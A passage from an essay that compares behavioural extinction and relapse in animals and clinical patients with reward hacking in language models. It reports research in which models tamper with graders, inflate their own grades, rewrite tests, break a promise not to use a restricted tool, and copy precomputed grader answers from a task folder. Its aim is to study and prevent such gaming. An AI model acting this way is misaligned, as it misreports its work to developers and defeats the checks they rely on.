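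Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives a broader measure, the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan found 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon. These figures combine tampering with the scorer and other misconduct, such as reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, so they don't measure tampering alone.

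Language models also seem to exploit false inputs. In another of Çağatan and Zhao's grids, the agent waters tomatoes but can also visit a square that makes every tomato look watered. GPT-5-mini's observed reward averaged 13.26, while a hidden score based on the real tomatoes averaged 3.41. For Qwen3-235B-Instruct, both averages were 5.01. But the prompts didn't explain the grid's purpose, and a model that reached that square by accident would have produced a similar gap.

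Çağatan and Zhao checked for this kind of confusion in the racing game. When they told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22. The reasoning version of the same model scored 48 without that instruction. The missing instruction therefore accounted for much of the problem, but even with it the Instruct model scored well below the reasoning version.

Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, found a larger effect of wording in a small experiment with GPT-6 Astra. The prompt described a test of the model's ability to play chess, and in all 20 attempts the model secretly used a chess engine. Without changing any reward, Hoang then added a definition of "your own ability" that required the model to work out its moves for itself. In 5 attempts with this definition, the model never used the engine, and it lost. The definition may have clarified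 the task, or it may have alerted the model that someone cared whether it used the engine.

Counting how often models cheat therefore can't identify what maintains the cheating, just as watching the boy couldn't identify what maintained his behavior. Identifying it requires an experiment that varies the consequence of cheating.

### A model that grades itself

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) studies reward tampering in models that score their own work. "Wireheading" is an older name for reward tampering, taken from the experiments with electrodes in rats. Self-evaluation is a practical concern because several training methods already use a model's judgments of its own answers.

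Africa and Ting begin with a proof that, under certain conditions, tampering yields more reward than acting honestly. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. In any situation, the agent can take what they call the wireheading action, which has an expected reward of 1. Honest actions have an expected reward of at most r, which is less than 1. The agent maximizes the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by γ once for every step of delay. Because γ is below 1, later rewards count for less.

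An agent that tampers at every step gets 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ). No policy can do better, since no reward exceeds 1. If the agent instead acts honestly once and then does whatever is best, it gets at most r now and γ/(1 − γ) afterward. The difference is at least

1/(1 − γ) − r − γ/(1 − γ) = 1 − r

Suppose r is 0.2 and γ is 0.9. Constant tampering yields a return of 10, while one honest action followed by the best possible future yields at most 0.2 + 9, or 9.2. The honest action therefore lowers the agent's return by at least 0.8. A different γ would change the totals but not this minimum, because the same best future can follow either action.

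The conclusion follows almost immediately from the assumptions, but the proof is useful because it makes them explicit. If honest work could earn a perfect score, the gap could shrink to zero. If developers stopped the agent after its first offense, it could no longer tamper in every situation, and the argument would fail. The proof also describes the best policy, which training may not find, because a model that never tries the wireheading action never gets a reward for it.

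To see what training does find, Africa and Ting trained two fairly small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks. The tasks were classifying movie reviews as positive or negative, solving single-digit arithmetic problems, and summarizing news articles in one sentence. The external score for summaries was ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. Training used the policy-gradient rule from the first section, with a moving average of recent rewards as the baseline.

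The conditions differed only in the role of the model's own grade. In Control, the model answered and received the external score as its reward. In Honest, it answered and then graded its answer between 0 and 1, but its reward was still the external score. In Selfgrade, it also answered and then graded its answer, but its own grade was the reward.

| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | What is the reward? | Grade inflation on summarization |
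|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No | External score | Not applicable |
| Honest | Yes | External score | About 0.55 |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade | About 0.92 |

Grade inflation here is the average self-assigned grade minus the average external score. With Llama on summarization, the reward in Selfgrade quickly rose to about 0.95, while the external score stayed near 0.05. In Control, the reward and the external score were both about 0.20. The model in Selfgrade had learned to give itself nearly perfect grades for summaries worse than those it wrote in Control, where it didn't grade itself.

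The effect was much smaller on tasks with clear right and wrong answers. Inflation in Selfgrade was about 0.20 on movie reviews, and in Honest it was close to zero or negative on both reviews and arithmetic. Africa and Ting suggest that an ambiguous task makes the certain reward from a high grade relatively more attractive early in training. Tampering did not always replace the task, since Mistral still got about 75% of the arithmetic right in Selfgrade while inflating its grades.

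### A functional analysis of a training run

The comparison between Honest and Selfgrade is structured like a functional analysis. The model can give itself a high grade in both conditions, but the grade affects its reward only in Selfgrade. Selfgrade therefore corresponds to the attention condition, and Honest to the play condition, where the boy gets attention whether or not he hits himself.

Africa and Ting could separate the effects of different conditions better than a clinician can. The boy takes part in every condition, so what he learns in one session may affect what he does in the next. Researchers can train a separate copy of a model under each condition, which prevents this carryover.

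The comparison between Honest and Selfgrade also mixes two effects. When the grade becomes the reward, the quality of the summary no longer affects the reward, so Selfgrade reinforces high grades and also stops reinforcing good summaries. Both changes increase the measured inflation. If the summaries in Honest scored about 0.20, as they did in Control, the average grade in Honest was about 0.75. In Selfgrade it was about 0.95. On these rounded figures, higher grades account for about 0.20 of the additional inflation in Selfgrade and worse summaries for about 0.15. An experimenter could separate the two effects by rewarding the external score in both conditions and adding the model's grade to the reward in only one.

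The same design would work for the coding model that rewrites its tests. Developers could train two copies on the same tasks and let both edit the test file. The grader would run the edited file for one copy and a protected original for the other. Both copies could make the same edits and receive the same message that all tests had passed. If rewriting became common only in the copy whose edits affected the score, reward would be the cause. The developers could then switch the graders, as the experimenters disconnected and reconnected the lights for M.S., and see whether the behavior switched too.

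Researchers would also need a way to distinguish tampering from harmless edits. *Steering RL Training* describes a suitable rule for programming problems in which a model can define the function that tests its own code. The model counts as reward hacking only if its code passes the tests it defined and fails the full set of original tests. Writing its own tests is still suspicious when the model also solves the problem, but the rule doesn't count this as reward hacking because the code would have passed the original tests anyway.

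The inflation of about 0.55 in the Honest condition is harder to interpret than the difference between the conditions. When the boy's hitting persists through many sessions alone, it suggests automatic reinforcement, but persistence doesn't support the same inference for a model. Only updates change a policy, and when the reward doesn't depend on the grade, they don't consistently raise or lower the grade. The model could keep overrating its summaries for all 500 rounds even if doing so never increased its reward.

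Africa and Ting attribute the remaining inflation to baseline overconfidence, which presumably came from the model's earlier training. Part of it may also come from the measure, because a good summary can share few words with the reference. If the model gives such a summary 0.75, that may be a reasonable estimate of its quality and still be far above its ROUGE score. This would help explain why the inflation nearly vanished on tasks with a single correct answer.

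Developers who stop a model's grades from affecting its reward can expect to remove the inflation that the reward produced, but not any inflation that was there before. Africa and Ting add that a more capable model might still inflate its grades if it understood that they could affect other things, such as whether its developers deploy it.

### Testing what a trained model expects

The experiments so far require training a model under different consequences. But developers often already have a trained model and want to know whether it does things because it expects a grader to reward them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what models believed about the grader.

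In one experiment, two copies of a model were each trained on invented articles and other documents. One copy learned that graders reward one style of Python loop and that users prefer another. The other copy learned the reverse. The prompts didn't mention these preferences, because a model that reads about a grader's preference in its instructions may suspect a test and change its behavior. The measure was how much more often the first copy wrote loops in the style it believed the grader rewarded than the second copy wrote them in that same style.

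A single copy wouldn't have been enough. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, points out that a model might adopt the grader's style because it infers that users like it too, or simply because it has recently read so much about it. The result is harder to explain in these ways when there are two copies and opposite preferences.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, which then turned out to be necessary for its task. The late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and 9% of the time if it had learned the reverse. For the early version,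 the figures were 40% and 24%. Reinforcement learning had apparently made the model far more sensitive to what it believed the grader rewarded.

In both conditions, the early version broke its promise less often than it had before reading any documents. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents made honesty more salient regardless of whose preference it was. The difference between the copies is therefore more informative than either percentage.

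The method also gave a plausible result where the researchers knew more about the model's history. They compared an ordinary version of the open model gpt-oss-120b with one that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. The average shift toward the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the ordinary version and 86 in the one trained to cheat.

A model's beliefs about reward aren't the same as the rewards that shaped it. A model may have learned to mark difficult tests as "skip" because this once earned a high score, and it may keep doing so without representing a grader. Changing its beliefs about the grader would then have little effect. To find out whether reward produced the habit, developers would have to repeat the training with a grader that gave no credit for skipped tests.

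## Why is self-supplied reinforcement hard to extinguish?

Developers who stop giving an agent credit for skipped tests are using extinction, as a therapist does when she stops responding to a boy who hits himself for attention. If he hits himself for the sensation instead, she can try to remove the sensation while he keeps hitting, or she can catch his hand before it lands. Clinicians use both methods, but some of the reinforcer tends to get through with either one.

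### Masking the sensation

In *Sensory Extinction*, Rincover (1978) tested with three autistic children whether sensations reinforce stereotypy. In sensory extinction, the child can still make the movement, but the experimenter masks or removes one of its sensory consequences. Behaviorist Book Club, a website that summarizes research for clinicians, gives the classic example of a child who likes to spin a plate. With carpet under it, the plate still spins but makes much less noise. For a child who flaps his fingers, a small vibrator taped to the back of the hand can mask the feeling of the movement, and a blindfold can remove the sight of it.

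Each child's stereotypy extinguished when Rincover removed a particular consequence of it and increased again when he restored the consequence. This consequence differed from child to child, as in his 1979 experiment with the light switches.

Extinction can work on a reinforcer that nobody delivers, provided the therapist has correctly guessed which sensation maintains the behavior. A child may spin a plate on a table for the noise, the sight or the feeling in his fingers. If he does it only for the sight, covering the table with carpet to muffle the noise removes none of the reinforcement. If he does it for both the sight and the noise, he may well carry on for the sight alone. He can also get the noise back by spinning the plate on a bare table.

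Success with one behavior may not carry over to others, either. In *Response covariation on self-stimulatory behaviors during sensory extinction procedures*, Maag and colleagues (1986) found that the benefit spread to a similar self-stimulatory behavior but not to a dissimilar one, as one would expect if the similar behavior produced the same sensation.

### Catching the hand

Response blocking means physically stopping a behavior before it is completed. For example, when a man raises his hand to put it in his mouth, a therapist puts her own hand in the way. If he then tries this less often, the cause could be extinction, because the movement no longer produces the sensation, or punishment, because the movement now leads to someone obstructing him.

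Blocking every attempt should reduce the behavior whether blocking works as extinction or as punishment. Lerman and Iwata (1996) saw that the predictions differ when the therapist blocks only some attempts. If blocking works as extinction, each unblocked attempt still produces the reinforcing sensation, so blocking half the attempts leaves the other half reinforced, which is often enough to maintain a behavior. If blocking works as punishment, the therapist still punishes half the attempts, and the behavior may stay low. Lerman and Iwata varied the proportion of attempts they blocked while treating a man's hand mouthing, and the results suggested that blocking worked as punishment.

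Smith, Russo and Le (1999), in *Distinguishing Between Extinction and Punishment Effects of Response Blocking*, repeated the procedure with a woman who poked her own eyes and found that blocking worked as extinction. FORRT's *A Methodology for Distinguishing Between Extinction and Punishment Effects*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists this as a failed replication. That seems a little harsh. The second study contradicted the idea that blocking generally works as punishment, but the method produced an interpretable result both times, and there is no reason a man's hand mouthing and a woman's eye poking should respond to blocking in the same way.

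Blocking can also reinforce the behavior it is meant to stop, because the therapist has to pay attention to someone in order to block him, and he may like the attention. Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Outcomes From a Brief Response Blocking Assessment*, tested blocking on arbitrary responses, which are easier to study than long-standing problem behavior. Blocking reduced responding in some participants, increased it in others, and had inconsistent effects in still others.

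The distinction matters to a parent who can't watch a child all day. If blocking punishes, a few missed attempts may do little harm. If it extinguishes, each missed attempt is reinforced, and a late block may be no better than a missed one. For two young men with automatically reinforced problem behavior, even brief delays severely weakened the treatment. (Blocking can also keep a behavior from ever being reinforced in the first place, but here the behavior is already established.)

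### Food one day in ten

Missed attempts are especially damaging because behavior that has been reinforced only occasionally tends to persist longer after reinforcement stops (the *partial reinforcement extinction effect*).

Suppose two dogs each check the kitchen counter once a day. One finds food every day, and the other finds it on one day in ten, at random. Then both owners stop leaving food there. The first dog has never found the counter empty before, but the second has done so hundreds of times. Under the second dog's old schedule, the chance of ten empty days in a row was 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. The chance of twenty was 12%, and only runs of 29 days or more had a chance below 5%. Dogs presumably don't calculate these probabilities, but the first weeks of extinction differ little from what the second dog is used to.

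An owner who clears the counter nine days out of ten puts her dog on an intermittent schedule of reinforcement, which makes its habit of taking food more persistent rather than partly extinguishing it. A child's rocking, by contrast, may be reinforced every time until a therapist starts to mask the sensation or block the movement. If the therapist does this inconsistently, her lapses create the intermittent schedule.

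Why the effect occurs is less clear. The arithmetic suggests that the animal is slow to detect the change. Two older theories propose that an animal on an intermittent schedule learns to keep responding when it is frustrated, or when it remembers that the last attempt failed. Rescorla (1999) tested these theories by mixing two signals in the same session, one always followed by reinforcement and the other only sometimes. Frustration and the memory of failure should have carried over between trials and affected responding to both signals, but responding to the intermittently reinforced signal still extinguished more slowly. Anselme and Güntürkün (2026) offer an evolutionary explanation. Food in the wild is unpredictable, so an animal that searches harder after a loss and comes back later will sometimes find food that it would have missed if it had learned to give up sooner. This may explain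 why persistence evolved, but not what psychological process produces it.

People show something similar. Lambert and colleagues had 69 adults with disabilities perform simple actions, mostly picking up and putting down a die, for food or sounds they liked, and then stopped the reinforcement. Participants who had received little of the reinforcer just beforehand persisted more than those who had received nearly as much as they wanted. The difference was larger after a thin schedule, which required many responses for each reinforcer.

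In *Relative reinforcer efficacy and persistence in extinction are significantly correlated*, Lambert, Hayward and colleagues (2026) asked whether a clinician could use how hard a person will work for a reinforcer before giving up to predict how persistently they will respond once reinforcement stops. Among 90 adults, the two were correlated, but too weakly to guide treatment.

### How extinguished behavior comes back

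Suppose an owner keeps her counter clear until her dog stops checking it. Four well-known effects can complicate this. In the first days, the dog may check more often than before (an *extinction burst*). After a month without checking, it may start again even though nothing else has changed (*spontaneous recovery*). It may check the counter at her sister's house, where it never learned that counters are empty (*renewal*, the return of an extinguished behavior after a change of context). And if she had been giving it biscuits for lying on a mat and runs out, it may leave the mat and return to the counter (*resurgence*, the return of a behavior when the reinforcer for an alternative stops).

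Bursts are less common than their reputation suggests. *Prevalence of the extinction burst and its attenuation during treatment* (1995) reports them in 24% of 113 data sets, and suggests that they are less likely when clinicians combine extinction with other procedures. According to Behaviorist Book Club, Muething and colleagues (2024) also found bursts in 24% of 108 clinical files. The bursts faded within the session, but they didn't get smaller when clinicians interrupted a treatment and restarted it. A 1999 review by Lerman and colleagues of 41 data sets on self-injury found bursts, increased aggression or both in nearly half. That figure is higher partly because it also counts aggression. A one-in-four chance of a burst is still serious for a boy who hits his head.

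Renewal looks common too. In *Renewal of challenging behavior in an intensive outpatient clinic*, Aggarwal, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) examined 749 changes of therapist, setting or task among 98 patients. Renewal followed 25% of the changes, and 71% of the patients had it at least once. In the first study of this kind, Muething and colleagues had found renewal after 42% of changes.

These figures lack a comparison with periods when nothing changed. Aggarwal and colleagues counted renewal if any of the three sessions after a change had a higher rate of problem behavior than all five sessions before it. If the rates varied only by chance, with no ties, the highest of the eight would fall in the last three sessions 3 times out of 8, or 37.5%. Ties between sessions with no problem behavior would lower this figure, as would steady improvement. Without applying the same rule to periods with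 no change, it is hard to know how much of the 25% the changes caused.

Aggarwal and colleagues also left out 26 people whose behavior was wholly or partly automatically reinforced. Muething, Call and colleagues (2022) studied such behavior specifically in *Prevalence of relapse of automatically maintained behavior resulting from context changes*. According to a Behaviorist Book Club discussion of the article, the chance of renewal, or relapse after a change of context, is about a third per change, whatever the behavior's function. Among people with automatically reinforced self-injury, renewal was about twice as likely when toys and company didn't reduce the behavior (Subtype 2) as when they did (Subtype 1).

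*Resurgence of Responding after Cessation of Response Independent Reinforcement* (Epstein and Skinner, 1980) describes an early demonstration of resurgence. When the animals stopped receiving free food, they resumed the old response at a high rate. In clinics, resurgence often follows functional communication training, in which a child learns to ask, for instance by handing over a picture card, for what he used to get by hitting himself. If his mother is on the telephone and ignores the card, he may hit himself again. *On the scope and characteristics of relapse when treating severe destructive behavior* (2022) reports resurgence in 76% of treatments and after about a third of the changes in reinforcement.

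Fisher, Greer and colleagues (2018), in *Minimizing resurgence of destructive behavior using behavioral momentum theory*, use a formula for how much of the behavior remains:

Bₜ/B₀ = 10^[−t(c + dr + pRₐ)/√(r + Rₐ)]

B₀ is the rate of the behavior before treatment, and Bₜ is its rate after time t in extinction. The behavior used to earn reinforcers at rate r, and the alternative earns them at rate Rₐ. The constant c represents the effect of breaking the contingency, d the effect of how noticeable the loss is, and p the effect of competition from the alternative.

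Rₐ appears twice because reinforcing the alternative has two effects. The numerator captures how it suppresses the problem behavior. It also makes that behavior more persistent, because the child associates the room with reinforcers regardless of what he did to get them, and this is why Rₐ is in the denominator too. When the alternative is no longer reinforced, the problem behavior is no longer suppressed but is still more persistent.

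To illustrate the size of the effect with made-up values, let r and Rₐ both be 60 per hour, c = 1, d = 0.001 and p = 0.05. After five sessions of treatment, the behavior is at 1.4% of its original rate, compared with 21% under extinction alone. If the alternative then stops producing reinforcement, the behavior jumps to 26% in the sixth session, when it would have fallen to 15% under extinction alone. With these values, the treatment reduces the behavior more while it lasts but leaves the child worse off when it lapses. Mace and colleagues, whom Fisher and colleagues cite, did find more resurgence after communication training with extinction than after extinction alone.

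Part of this has a simpler explanation. A dog that spends all day on its mat earning biscuits never checks the counter, so it never learns that the counter is empty. Experiments with rats supported this explanation, because reinforcing an alternative response at a high rate had much the same effect as physically preventing the old one.

According to the formula, thinning the schedule of reinforcement before and during treatment, and making treatment longer, should reduce resurgence. Fisher and colleagues made all three changes with four children and got less resurgence, though we can't tell which changes helped. Thinning the schedule before treatment seems to conflict with the example of the dog that finds food one day in ten, and Lambert and colleagues concluded from their study of 69 adults that the drawbacks of thinning beforehand may outweigh the benefits.

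*Context and behavioral processes in extinction* (Bouton, 2004) offers a more general account of relapse. It reviews evidence that extinction leaves the original learning intact and adds new learning that depends heavily on context. The dog still knows that counters hold food, but has also learned that this counter, in this kitchen, doesn't. The evidence comes from Pavlovian experiments, in which a signal predicts food or shock regardless of what the animal does, so applying it to counter-surfing, where the dog gets food through its own actions, requires a further inference.

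Relapse may be the wrong word for the return of much automatically reinforced behavior. If a therapist gives a child toys that compete with rocking and the toys break, the child will probably rock again. Unless the therapist also masked the sensation of rocking, the rocking still produced its reinforcer during treatment, so it was never extinguished.

### When an exploit stops paying

Developers can completely cut off the reinforcer for rewriting tests by running the grader from a protected copy. Whether the rewriting then extinguishes depends on what else the model tries.

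Many language models learn from groups of rollouts on the same task. In the method that Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the training procedure compares each rollout's reward with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The advantage replaces R − b in the update from the first section, so a rollout with zero advantage does not change the policy.

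Suppose the model produces eight rollouts and rewrites the tests in all of them. The protected grader gives each a 0. Every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) Although the exploit failed all eight times, the model is exactly as likely to use it as before.

Now suppose one of the eight rollouts is an honest repair that works and scores 1. The mean is 1/8, or 0.125, and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.33. The honest rollout has an advantage of 0.875/0.33, or about 2.65, and each of the other seven has an advantage of −0.125/0.33, or about −0.38. Training now makes the repair more likely and the exploit less likely.

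| Honest successes in a group of eight | Advantage of each honest success | Advantage of each failed exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None to score | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |

Training penalizes each exploit more strongly as honest work succeeds more often, so the exploit is hardest to remove when it has almost completely replaced honest work. Suppose the model attempts an honest repair in 10% of its rollouts and a fifth of those work. Then only 2% of rollouts earn any reward, and about 85% of groups contain no success and teach the model nothing. An honest repair that fails also gets the same −0.38 as an exploit in the same group, although the developers presumably want more such attempts.

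A moving average of recent rewards, the baseline Africa and Ting used, seems at first to solve the problem. If the exploit has been earning 1 every time, the baseline is near 1 when the developers fix the grader. A failed exploit then gets about 0 − 1 = −1, which should make the exploit much less likely.

But a failed honest repair gets −1 too. Take the one-parameter model from the first section, with a step size of 1, and let it rewrite the tests in 90% of its attempts. The gradient for a rewrite is now 0.1, so a failed rewrite lowers θ by 0.1. The gradient for an honest repair is −0.9, so a failed repair raises θ by 0.9. The average change is 0.9 × (−0.1) + 0.1 × 0.9, which is zero. The policy may drift in either direction by chance, but training doesn't consistently make the exploit less likely. This holds for any baseline that doesn't depend on the current action, because policy-gradient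 training responds on average only to differences in reward between the model's possible actions.

The comparison with animals fails here. A pigeon that no longer gets food for raising its head stops raising it, even if nothing else it does brings food, because it can stand still, which takes less effort. The model, however, has to write something in every rollout, and its probabilities always add up to 1, so it can't do less of one thing without doing more of another.

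Developers can reintroduce something like effort by penalizing length. If each overlong rollout loses 0.01, and seven long exploits and one short honest attempt all fail, the advantages are again about −0.38 for each exploit and 2.65 for the honest attempt, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies even a tiny difference. The same penalty would favor the exploit if the exploit were shorter. Many developers also penalize a model for moving too far from an earlier version of itself. If the earlier version rarely used the exploit, this penalty can weaken the exploit even when every rollout scores 0. Without a penalty like these, the exploit declines only if something else scores higher.

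The partial reinforcement effect doesn't follow from these updates either. In the one-parameter model, past rewards affect behavior only through θ, so two copies that both rewrite the tests half the time will respond identically to a repaired grader, even if the exploit was rewarded every time for one and one time in ten for the other. But a language model may learn to be persistent if it can try an exploit several times within a rollout. If the tenth try sometimes works, training reinforces the whole rollout, including the nine failed tries before it.

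### Does trained-away behavior return in models?

The best-supported similarity with animals is that suppressing a behavior doesn't necessarily erase what produces it. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji and colleagues (2025) trained models toward one kind of behavior and then toward the opposite. The models lost the first behavior quickly until they behaved much as they had after their original training on text, and then changed much more slowly. The tendency to revert was stronger in larger models and in those with more original training.

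Work on *unlearning*, which tries to remove particular knowledge or abilities from a model, suggests the same. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu et al., 2025) reports that models that seemed to have forgotten something often recovered it after minimal further training. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki et al., 2024) reports that training on just ten unrelated examples could restore most of the hazardous knowledge that one method had removed.

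This resembles what happens in Bouton's account of extinction, but the mechanism may be quite different. These experiments also don't involve an exploit that stopped being rewarded. To test that case, developers could train a model to use an exploit, repair the grader and reward honest work until the exploit disappears, and then break the grader again. If the model took up the exploit faster than a copy that had never been trained to use it, even when both started from the same low rate, some of the earlier learning must have survived. The one-parameter model predicts no difference, because a rate of 1% corresponds to the same θ however the model reached it, but a network with billions of parameters could keep the skill while rarely using it.

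There is also behavioral evidence for something like renewal, in which a behavior that has stopped in one setting returns in another. For example, a dog that has stopped checking counters in one house may start again in another. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) found that safety training with chat-like prompts could make a model behave well in chat while it still misbehaved in agentic work. The model may never have stopped misbehaving in agentic work, so it is safer to call this a failure to generalize than a relapse.

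A model doesn't show spontaneous recovery in the sense that the dog does. The dog changes over the month, whether because it forgets, gets hungrier or loses track of how recently the counter was empty. A model's parameters don't change between updates, so if developers run it a month later on the same input with the same settings, it has the same probability of using the exploit. If the exploit comes back, somebody has changed the model or its situation.

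The update doesn't produce an extinction burst either. A coding agent may repeat a failed command five times in a row, which looks like someone flipping a dead light switch, but its parameters don't change during the rollout. It repeats the command because earlier training made repetition likely after a failure.

Resurgence could happen within a rollout, without any change to the model's parameters. A model may have learned to try an honest repair first and to rewrite the tests only when that fails. It would seem to have stopped using the exploit while its tasks were easy, then use it again on the first task it couldn't solve. The update wouldn't bring the exploit back, because if neither honest repairs nor the exploit earn anything, all eight rollouts score 0.

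## Is it better to prevent the first success than to correct the behavior later?

A dog that has never found food on a counter has no habit to extinguish or relapse into. *Antecedent control* means changing the conditions before a behavior rather than its consequences. The relevant kind here makes it impossible for the behavior to succeed, so nothing reinforces it.

An owner can keep a dog from stealing food by clearing the counter, so that the dog finds nothing if it jumps up, or by putting a gate across the kitchen door, so that it can't try. The two methods have much the same effect on a dog that has never stolen food. But if the dog already has the habit, only the cleared counter allows extinction, because extinction requires the behavior to occur and fail.

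### Trainers' advice and experimental evidence

Trainers strongly favor prevention. The American Kennel Club tells owners to keep food off the counter from the start, because a dog that never finds food there won't learn to look for it. *Dog Counter Surfing*, a guide from the animal welfare charity Best Friends, warns that one or two finds are enough to keep a dog looking. It recommends using a crate or gate during cooking and wiping the counter afterward, since licking up residue can be as rewarding as a snack. It also recommends cues such as "leave it," but notes that these work only when the owner is there to give them.

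This advice fits what we know about reinforcement, but neither guide cites an experiment. Clinical research doesn't supply the missing evidence. *Within‐subject analysis of a prevention strategy for problem behavior* notes that relatively few studies have looked at how to keep problem behavior from developing, despite decades of work on what maintains it.

Some of the best evidence on stolen food comes from an experiment in Durango, Colorado, where black bears raid household garbage. In *Assessing Ecological and Social Outcomes of a Bear-Proofing Experiment*, Johnson, Lewis and colleagues (2018) randomly chose one area for treatment in each of two parts of the city and kept a similar area as a control. Residents of the treatment areas received 1,110 bear-resistant bins and reminders to lock them, and the local garbage rules were enforced more strictly there. Strewn trash was then 60% less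 common in the treatment areas than in the control areas. Most of the benefit came once about 60% of households were securing their garbage.

The effect was immediate, which suggests that the bins worked at first simply by keeping bears out. They may also have taught bears to avoid the areas that had them. In *Bears avoid residential neighborhoods in response to the experimental reduction* (2025), which used data from collared female bears in the same experiment, estimated use of the treatment areas fell by about 30% between 2013 and 2016, while use of the control areas rose by about 10%. But only seven bears contributed to the estimated effect of the bins, and different bears wore collars in different years. The bears could also still find garbage in the control areas, so they may have gone there for it instead of giving up the habit.

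Many of these bears had presumably eaten garbage before the bins arrived, so the experiment doesn't compare prevention with correction. *Does Aversive Conditioning Reduce Human–Black Bear Conflict?* (Mazur, 2010) comes closer to that comparison. Between 2002 and 2005, Mazur tested chasing, pepper spray and projectiles on about 150 bears in Sequoia National Park. The treatments kept bears that weren't yet used to human food from acquiring the habit. Of 29 bears that already had the habit, 17 gave it up, 6 needed continual treatment, and the other 6 were killed or relocated. Treatment worked best soon after a bear had obtained human food.

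These results favor acting early. But the bears that had learned to take human food may have been bolder or hungrier to begin with, which could explain part of the difference. Chasing a bear also punishes it rather than blocking its access to food.

### What happens when the barrier is gone

Clinicians face this question with *elopement*, their term for leaving a place or a caregiver without permission. It can be fatal, so many families rely on locks, alarms and gates. Nevill, Crawford and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Retrospective Consecutive Controlled Case Series Analysis of the Assessment and Treatment* that such measures restrict the opportunity to leave without teaching a safe alternative.

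One of their patients was a large 21-year-old who ran off to get to preferred items. Before treatment, the patient left or tried to leave 2.43 times a minute. Therapists then provided other attractive items for free and blocked every attempt, and the rate fell by 99.8%. When they briefly stopped blocking but kept providing the items, the rate averaged about 0.45 times a minute, still 81% below the original, but it was rising. The therapists next added a prompt to hold an adult's hand, and the adult let go if the patient tried to leave. The rate was then 98.8% below the original.

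The count included failed attempts, so the patient had almost stopped trying to run off while the therapists were blocking. Blocking had taught the patient something, but perhaps only that leaving fails when someone is in the way. With nobody in the way, running off presumably led to the items again. Holding hands gave the patient something else to do while walking.

This is a single case, and the reinforcer was access to items rather than a sensation, so it is better evidence about counter-surfing than about rocking. A year behind a gate doesn't teach a dog to leave the counter alone, so a dog that stole food before its owner put up the gate may well do so again when she takes it down.

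### Closing loopholes before training

A developer has the same two options as the dog's owner. One is to have the grader run a protected copy of the tests, so the model can edit its own copy but gains nothing, like a dog that jumps on a cleared counter. The other is to make the test file read-only, so the model can't edit it at all, like a dog behind a gate.

Either approach is easiest before training, when the model seldom tries the exploit and some of its honest attempts succeed. Training can then make the exploit even rarer, which is much harder once the exploit has displaced honest work.

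Rare use doesn't make a loophole safe to leave open. A training run with 4,000 problems, five passes, and eight attempts at each problem per pass includes 160,000 attempts. If the model initially uses an exploit once in 10,000 attempts, we should expect about 16 successes, even before counting the extra ones that reinforcement would produce.

Designers also have to protect the feedback that shapes the grader. In the grid of rocks and diamonds, the agent escaped correction by walking around the user. Designers could prevent this by delivering corrections wherever the agent went. When a grader learns from human preferences, designers could collect those preferences on another model's answers, so that the model in training couldn't influence its own grader. But the grader would then have less data on the kind of answers it has to score.

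*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how much a better-protected environment helps. It gave 13 models from 2024 and 2025 multi-step jobs such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. One job was to find certain entries in a large log, which took about eight tool calls to do honestly. OpenAI's o3 instead listed the contents of the task folder, found a file of precomputed answers meant for the grader, and copied them in two calls.

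Thaman then hardened the environment by removing stray files, randomizing intermediate outputs, verifying each step, and strictly isolating the grader. Across all models, exploits fell from 6.5% of runs to 0.8%, while the success rate hardly changed (83.2% before and 82.8% after). Each measure alone left the exploit rate between 3.8% and 5.2%, so no single loophole accounted for most of the exploits.

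None of the models learned anything from this, because Thaman tested finished models without training them. If o3 went back to the original environment, it would presumably copy the answers again. Hardening here is purely a gate, and it helps only while it stays in place.

The benchmark also offers some indirect evidence about where the exploits came from. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and their original training on text. V3 was then trained mainly to imitate examples, and R1-Zero mainly by reinforcement learning. V3 used exploits in 0.6% of runs and R1-Zero in 13.9%. We would expect this difference if exploits had earned R1-Zero rewards during training. But the models' later training also differed in other ways, and the benchmark can't show what either model's training rewarded.

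A low exploit rate on easy tasks isn't a reason to leave out the barrier. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 used no exploits on the standard tasks. On harder versions with the same loopholes, they used exploits in 1.8% and 1.2% of runs. Neither increase is significant on its own, but the exploit rate rose for all 13 models.

### Countdown-Code: prevention and correction compared

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, compared several ways of stopping an exploit, some earlier than others. In their task, a model must combine a few given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, using each number once. It returns two files, one with the problem and its answer and the other with the test, and it can edit both.

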